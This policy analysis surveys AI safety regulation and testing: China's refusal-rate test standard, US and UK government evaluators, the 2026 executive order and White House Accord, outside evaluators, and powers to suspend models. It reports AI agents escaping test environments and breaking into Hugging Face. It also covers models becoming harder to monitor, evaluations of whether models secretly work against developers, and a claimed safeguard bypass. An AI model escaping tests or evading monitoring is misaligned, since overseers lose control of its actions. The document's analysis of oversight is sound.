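| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, endangering someone's health |
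| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers in, for example, medical information |

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions of its own and updates them every month. It must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for every other risk. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

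A company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when its model refuses. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the company checks a random sample, and it cannot use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, then filters everything it has kept. The final checks use these samples and pass marks:

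| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
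| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples of questions. People accept 930 of its 1,000 answers and the software accepts 915, so it passes both checks. It also passes the next check by refusing 288 (96 percent) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it refuses 21 (7 percent) of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15 (5 percent). The model's output fails because it has to meet every threshold.

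The company then retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but the number it correctly refuses drops from 288 to 282. That is 94 percent of the questions it should refuse, so it fails again, this time for being too permissive.

### How far the test reaches severe harm

None of the standard's 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of human control. A company could include a question about making nerve gas in its tests for terrorism or endangering health, but the standard does not require one.

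The scoring also suits offensive content better than catastrophic misuse. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks about someone's occupation but hardly for working instructions for a chemical weapon. Because the score is an average, a model can pass even if it fails one subject completely. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concerned terrorism and the 1,000-question sample had the same mix, the model could answer all 25 terrorism questions unacceptably and still score 97.5 percent. But "socialist core values" questions make up at least a fifth of a bank of 2,000, so a model that ignored those rules altogether would fail.

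The test also measures a model's answers rather than its abilities. A Chinese tester who asked a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus would only have to check whether the reply was acceptable. A refusal would pass, even if a slightly reworded question got the full instructions. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires an estimate of how much the model could help an attacker.

In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This instruction appeared in a section of general provisions, and TC260 attached no specific test to it. The 2025 standard has no such section.

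### Frontier risks in Chinese policy

The sentence disappeared from the standard as Chinese policy documents began to mention these risks more often. In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency team published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models, and adds preventing loss of control as a principle. It also proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The framework is guidance and doesn't require companies to run any tests.

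A month later, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Mondaq describes it as supporting AI development while stressing ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. This puts AI risk into a national law, but more detailed rules would still have to set the standards for passing tests for particular dangers.

Some testing for severe risks already takes place outside the filing procedure. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported that it had tested fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but has not published the results.

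Seventeen Chinese companies also promised in December 2024 to assess models before release, and an updated pledge in July 2025 mentioned misuse in "frontier fields". That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that crossed a red line, for instance by making biological weapons easier to acquire, could face limits on its release or further development. The framework is voluntary, like those the US companies wrote before SB 53.

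The government moved closer to binding rules in 2026, mainly for AI agents. In May, three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in a policy that requires developers to improve how they detect and stop improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, believes would be the world's first. On 1 September, a senior CAC official warned of frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

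A separate state-led project is building a benchmark for model safety. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists data leaks and hallucinations (invented facts) among the concerns it addresses. These are much closer to the risks the existing standard covers than to weapons or loss of control, so the planned standard for agents looks like the better sign of whether China will make frontier testing compulsory.

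### Open weights and internal use

The standard applies to services that generate content for the public, for example through a chat window or a programming interface. On a plain reading, a laboratory that only posts a model's weights for download provides no such service and does not have to file, but a company that then runs the model as a public chatbot in China must. This leaves a large gap, because many leading Chinese developers release their weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

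China may soon control such releases as technology exports. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime. Most of the proposals concern AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporting a model is harder to define than exporting a metal ingot, so it is uncertain how the rules would treat weights on a public website. An export licence would mainly control who gets the technology and would not replace a safety test.

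The filing procedure also does not cover models used only by a company's own staff, however capable they are. An August 2025 draft on ethics reviews would apply earlier, at the research stage, and would require an additional expert review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems.

### Strict about launch, narrow about danger

China's regime is arguably the strictest in force in its procedure. The state sets the pass marks and the regulator decides when the filing is complete, even for a small chatbot. Neither the EU nor California sets pass marks or requires government approval before release.

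The regime looks much less strict as a safeguard against catastrophe. It might give a high score to a model that could plan a sophisticated cyberattack and fail a harmless one that spoke too freely about Chinese politics. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes political requirements as increasingly part of how developers design AI systems. Carvao sees a similarity between China's procedure and the new US testing agreements, since both governments want to see models before release, but he warns the US to limit its reviews to clearly defined, high-risk capabilities.

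Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers adopt safety frameworks. They think these requirements could build on the existing assessments and numerical thresholds. That is plausible, because the regulator already has the authority, the forms and the companies' attention. But the regulator would need people who can judge whether a model could help someone make a virus or carry out a cyberattack, which is much harder than judging whether an answer is offensive. It would also have to test models before developers release their weights, when there may be no public service to file.

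## Who tests the models: government institutes and external evaluators

A few governments already employ people who can make such judgements. The best-known groups are UK AISI and a small US centre, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

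### How a government test runs

Neither the British nor the American centre can order a company to hand over a model, so a test starts with an agreement. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked with the centre since 2024, had signed updated versions of their agreements. The agreements cover tests before and after release.

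The company then gives the testers access to the model, often in an unreleased version. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. A refusal from an ordinary chatbot doesn't show what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards. A thorough tester therefore wants the version with reduced safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the ordinary version to measure how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

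CAISI mainly tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which probably helps most with weapons, because a good test question about building one may itself contain classified information.

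After a test, the findings go to the developer and to other parts of the government, but the developer doesn't have to act on them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That is true if the company wants to ignore the result, but a developer that learns about a flaw before release often has its own reasons to fix it. A government that knows a model can break into hospital computers can also at least warn the hospitals.

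By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The number of models tested may be smaller, since CAISI could have evaluated some more than once.

Tests can also do damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies issued on 16 October 2026 for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies advise testers to assume that an agent will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Testers should therefore give it as little access as possible, run it on machines used only once, and let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They also need a quick way to shut it down.

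### Four government bodies

The EU and South Korea have placed their testing bodies on a firmer legal footing than the UK and the US have:

| Body | Legal basis | How it gets access | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | No legal mandate | Companies choose to submit models | About $80 million a year |
| US CAISSI | No law of its own as of May 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five developers | $10 million a year |
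| EU AI Office | AI Act | Companies must send documents; the Commission can demand access to the model | Part of the Commission's budget |
| South Korea's AI safety institute | Framework Act | Cooperation with companies | Part of a state research institute |

The US amount comes from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The British figure in the table is calculated from that ratio. The American centre's whole budget would buy about 34 GPUs at the price South Korea expects to pay in 2027. Raising it to the British level would cost roughly another $70 million a year, or about 9 percent of what US agencies committed to AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024.

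The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the company's documents leave questions open or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Normally, though, the office reads what the developer sends. South Korea's institute mostly studies risks and develops ways to test for them, and developers don't need its approval to release a model.

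UK AISI has no legal rights comparable to the AI Office's, yet it published the detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview. It got access because Anthropic, an American company, wanted the test. Voluntary access works well as long as developers value the institute's skills. It also gives the institute a reason not to upset them, because a company that dislikes one report could refuse to share its next model. The AI Office doesn't have this problem, but its legal rights are of little use unless it has staff who know how to evaluate the models they get.

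### The order of 2 June 2026

The May agreements left testing with CAISI, a civilian centre inside the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, published in full in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It made the Treasury and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, responsible for a new but similar testing process. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret systems. The lead agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

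The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

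The 30 days come before release to those partners, which can be much earlier than the public release. The developer in the earlier example plans a public release on 1 June 2027. If it wanted banks and power companies to have the model from 1 May, the government's 30 days would begin on 1 April. The model report might also be due in California by 1 May, because giving a model to banks for everyday use counts as a release there.

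Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the model for three days would still be within the framework. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading its testing provisions as permission for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with what it calls Biden's "top-down" approach. Biden's order did not require approval either, but its reporting duties were binding, while Trump's framework is voluntary.

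The law firm Ropes & Gray says in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a voluntary process could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet once most of their competitors take part. For example, a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that the NSA had already seen.

The benchmark has a narrower purpose than CAISI's tests. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask whether its model exceeds it. A developer could work this out in advance if the threshold were 10^26 operations.

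Some secrecy makes sense because if the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government. But outside experts cannot tell whether the benchmark is any good without seeing the tasks. Ropes & Gray also point out that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard.

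### What the US had put into practice by December

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, two days after the agencies' deadline. It did not publish the document, the test measures or the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Lawmakers were already complaining about an "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

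In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework, arguing that a government process for reviewing frontier models should be public. The White House had still not released it a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to how long tests last, who sees the results and what companies get in return, so the White House could publish these details.

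CAISI lost most of its public role but kept testing models internally. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. White House officials also had it remove the May announcement of its new agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, some of whom said the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

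In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, AP found that the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

At the start of December, the US therefore had a finished framework, a secret benchmark and working relationships between the government and the main developers. It is much less clear how many models have gone through the new process. No public account shows that a company used the 30-day window or changed a model because of what the NSA found.

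### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. This group differs from the group of companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft did not sign the accord, although it has an agreement, and two of the signatories' companies, Meta and Nvidia, were not among the five developers named in May.

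According to Mascellino's summary, the accord describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

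Large companies already control their finances in much this way. The design is better than a single test before release because it covers training and internal use. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Under the text, the measures could later become law.

At first the accord had no deadlines, and in November AP noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. That changed somewhat on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and the White House announced dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to the following:

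- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls
- by 31 January 2027, aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance

As with the Seoul commitments, these promises are easier to check because they have dates. On 1 January 2027, journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. They will find it much harder to learn what the auditor may examine or what "minimum" means, because each company can still decide both for itself.

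### What private evaluators do

An outside evaluator tests the model itself, for example to find out whether it can help someone grow a virus, while an outside auditor checks whether the company ran the virus test it had promised and acted on the result. The same firm may do both jobs.

Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. An audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but someone still has to test the model and judge whether those rules are strict enough. For example, a company whose rules treat only scores above 80 percent on a virology test as dangerous could pass its audit, even if most virologists would have set the threshold at 50 percent.

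OpenAI has gone further than the audits in one respect, by letting outsiders look at how it trains its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes its agreements with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in two separate assessments |
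| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults |

*Alignment* here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, the systems that monitor the model, and versions of the model saved at different points in its training. They can also talk to the engineers. Apollo will get records of suspicious behaviour and of what OpenAI did about it, so it can look for incidents that a test of the finished model might never reproduce.

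Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company over a longer period. OpenAI describes the four agreements as a first phase, with embedded work to follow, and says they support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI announced the agreements in the same week that California's attorney general sued it over safety incidents, which gave it a strong reason to show that outsiders were checking its work but doesn't make their access less useful.

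Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, raised with AP the question of what government testing is for if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that none of the four evaluators' announced tasks centres on whether a model can help make weapons. A government has secret knowledge about weapons and doesn't need the developer's business, while a private evaluator can spend months with the training data and staff, access that CAISI's agreements don't clearly offer. Governments would lose a lot by relying on either alone.

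### Who pays, and who can stop the test

Under the accord, the company hires its own auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. AP says more generally that large developers can limit what private evaluators see or stop working with them.

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to weaken this dependence. California has adopted laws on independent audits and assessments, according to CBS News. As introduced in 2025, the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Registration makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, but the developer still chooses who does the work. SB 813, introduced the same year, would originally have let the attorney general designate private organisations that could certify models.

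A stronger remedy would be for a state to assign the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers. New York already uses this kind of levy to make large developers share the running costs of its AI office. Developers would probably object that the state might send someone who didn't understand their systems. That concern is reasonable because few people are qualified, but the state could let a company reject one candidate without letting it choose the auditor.

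Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, and had given up his shares in the company to take the position. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

Critics worry that a centre reporting to the White House might soften its findings to please the president or the industry. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. More money would be welcome, but extra staff would do little for the public if the White House decided which results to release. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these jobs.

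Congress could give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis, which would make it harder for a president to sideline it. Lawmakers had proposed this by May 2026, but no bill had passed. A law that also required CAISI to publish its results would help more. The US road safety agency publishes its crash-test data, which makes it hard for a manufacturer or politician to hide a result they dislike. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, so AI test results can be made public too, at least when they don't reveal anything secret.

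### Security clearance

People without a security clearance cannot see classified tests, so an academic who thinks the NSA's benchmark is too easy cannot check. Private evaluators may know how a model behaved during training, while government testers know which hacking techniques are most dangerous, and each group may be unable to share what it knows with the other.

The June order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Sharing would be more reliable if the government gave a few people at each evaluator security clearances in advance and published a short unclassified summary of every test, with the model's name, the kinds of danger examined and the general result. The security agencies would still have to decide what was safe to include, and they might reasonably leave out almost everything about an unreleased model until its launch.

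Foreign developers have a bigger problem than clearance, because a French or Canadian company that submitted its model to the NSA would be giving one of its most valuable products to a foreign intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray warns that this could raise security concerns in the company's own country and push American and foreign AI companies further apart. Such a company might be more willing to let UK AISI or another civilian institute test its model if the US would accept the results.

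### Liability

A company that asks for a test may create evidence against itself. For example, an evaluator might report that a model can find flaws in hospital software, and the company might then release the model with a weak filter. If someone used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want that report. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to ask for the test.

Ropes & Gray raises this problem with another part of the June order, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software flaws. A court could later order companies to produce that information. The firm thinks a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies that take part, but advises them to check whether the law covers everything they share.

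The original version of SB 813 proposed a broader remedy, which would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage if one of the designated organisations had certified the model. This would have encouraged developers to seek a review, but it would also have given them a reason to choose a lenient organisation, and organisations competing for their business might have lowered their standards. The state could have reduced that risk by withdrawing the licence of any organisation whose certified models kept causing harm, but only after the harm had occurred.

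A narrower protection would avoid some of these problems. Legislators could protect a company from penalties for commissioning a test and sharing its results, while leaving it fully liable for what it did afterwards. In the hospital example, the company would face no extra penalty for looking for the danger, but it would still be liable for the weak filter.

Evaluators also face legal risks. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An evaluator who tests a model's hacking skills on a simulated network faces little risk. But if the agent escapes and gets into a stranger's system, the evaluator may have to show that nobody intended it. The October practices, which include restricted connections and single-use machines, would reduce the chance of such an accident and give evaluators who follow them evidence that they took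 care.

### The shortage of testers

All of these remedies need people who can test a frontier model, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the US go into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. University researchers often depend on companies for access to computers, which can influence what they study.

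Conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse. A government that refuses to hire anyone who has worked at a leading developer rules out many of the best candidates. Burns lost the job even though he had given up his shares, the usual remedy, and other people at these companies will have noticed. A clear rule would be fairer to them and more useful to the government. It could let former employees lead a testing centre once they have sold their shares, but bar them from taking part in tests of their old employer's models for a year or two.

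More funding would also help. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, although a developer also benefits from dealing with a single testing centre it knows well. The June order required the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. This may bring in people who can test models' hacking skills, but it doesn't add biology specialists.

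Demand for testers is about to grow. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the US, six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require audits a year later. If there aren't enough qualified testers, companies may have to hire general auditing firms that check procedures but don't know how to test a model. Governments could ease a shortage by accepting one another's results, so that a developer selling in Chicago, London and Brussels needs one thorough test of its model's biological knowledge instead of three hurried ones.

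## Powers to delay, block or withdraw a model

Even a good test achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. A government can require approval before release, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, or fine the company afterwards. China's filing procedure is a form of approval, although it mostly concerns what chatbots write. The EU can issue orders and fines, while California and New York rely on fines. The US federal government has no law designed for these purposes, but in June 2026 it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

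The best power for a regulator to use depends on how a company releases its model. If people use the model through the company's own servers, the company can switch it off within hours. If the company has published the weights, a withdrawal order doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A fine doesn't remove them either, though it may deter other companies. Approval before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models.

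### What the European Commission can do

The Commission usually starts by asking a company for information. It can then evaluate the model and require the company to reduce the risks. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Suppose the developer that treats only virology scores above 80 percent as dangerous releases its model in the EU. The AI Office could ask the developer why it chose 80 percent, test the model itself, and then require a filter for questions about growing viruses. If the developer refused, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the EU.

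The Commission can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Act's overall maximum of 7 percent, which some reports mention, does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models.

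By late November 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the two companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before the public heard of them. The Commission later sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies. Some were about copyright, and others were about how the largest developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release.

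On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office was still analysing the first answers and that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her comments suggest that no formal investigation had begun, although some news outlets had already described the requests as one. The new questions cover how many incidents happened, which ones affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

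The Commission may not have been able to stop these incidents, because they happened during tests. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On the official's reading, the Commission could act against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in only after the agents had escaped, and OpenAI could still challenge that action in court.

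Four months is a short time for a regulator to build up evidence, and the Commission is still setting up its own secure environments for testing models. It has also shown that it will penalize large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But the groups calling for it to do more than ask questions have a good argument. They point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asking questions only gets the Commission more self-reported information.

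### Fines for a company with $20 billion in turnover

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, which earns about $55 million a day, the maximum fines look like this:

| Place | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it |
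| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | $600 million | 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |

California would need to prove 600 violations to reach the EU's maximum fine. This comparison understates the states' power, because a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and can force a company to hand over internal documents. Regulators also often impose much less than the EU maximum. But if a safety test would delay a launch by a week and cost the company $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine for skipping the test gives it little financial reason to run it.

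New York's registration requirement may be a stronger tool. The state says it can act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The state could not use the requirement to block a dangerous model from a company that had registered correctly.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

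The Commerce Department acted after another US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This could reportedly give users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method was essentially asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that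 unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But the government had given the company only verbal evidence and did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making machines to particular Chinese buyers. This letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services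 of countries such as China and Russia.

Both were a poor fit. Using a model over the internet doesn't give the user a copy of it, and the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks it now. The military intelligence rule also covers particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

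On 26 June, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Because the suspension lasted only 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

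The episode showed that the government can take a model offline within hours, at least when the company cooperates. It also showed that companies have little protection against mistaken or politically motivated orders. Some observers suspected a political motive because the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and didn't restrict other companies' models in the same way. The suspicion is hard to test without the government's evidence. However, Just Security points out that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

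### The federal proposals

Congress is considering several ways to create such a process:

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Serious cyber threats; help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Before release and before deploying a substantially modified model |
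| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | During development, internal use or deployment |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government; companies can challenge the decision in federal court | The model is unsafe; details under discussion | At release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent and very large harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | At release or during use |

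#### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the four that would delay the release of every covered model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it and could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

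The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, MeriTalk reports. This would stop an agency from delaying a model by doing nothing. However, an agency with too few testers could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill has no general waiting period. It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds.

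The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary decision that the risk exists. Suppose the bill were law and the secretary served such an order on the example developer on its launch day, 1 June 2027. The developer could request a hearing until 11 June. If it made the request on that last day, the secretary would have to decide by 11 July, and the provisional order would lapse on 16 July at the latest. A final order issued on 11 July would last until 9 October. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with new written findings.

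The developer could not ask a court to review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June suspension, without a judge looking at the evidence.

But the secretary would have to show the company the evidence and prove at the hearing that it supports the order. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. Anthropic had neither protection in June.

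The penalties are much higher than those in the state laws. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison sentence would probably deter a company that earns $55 million a day more than the fines would.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one.

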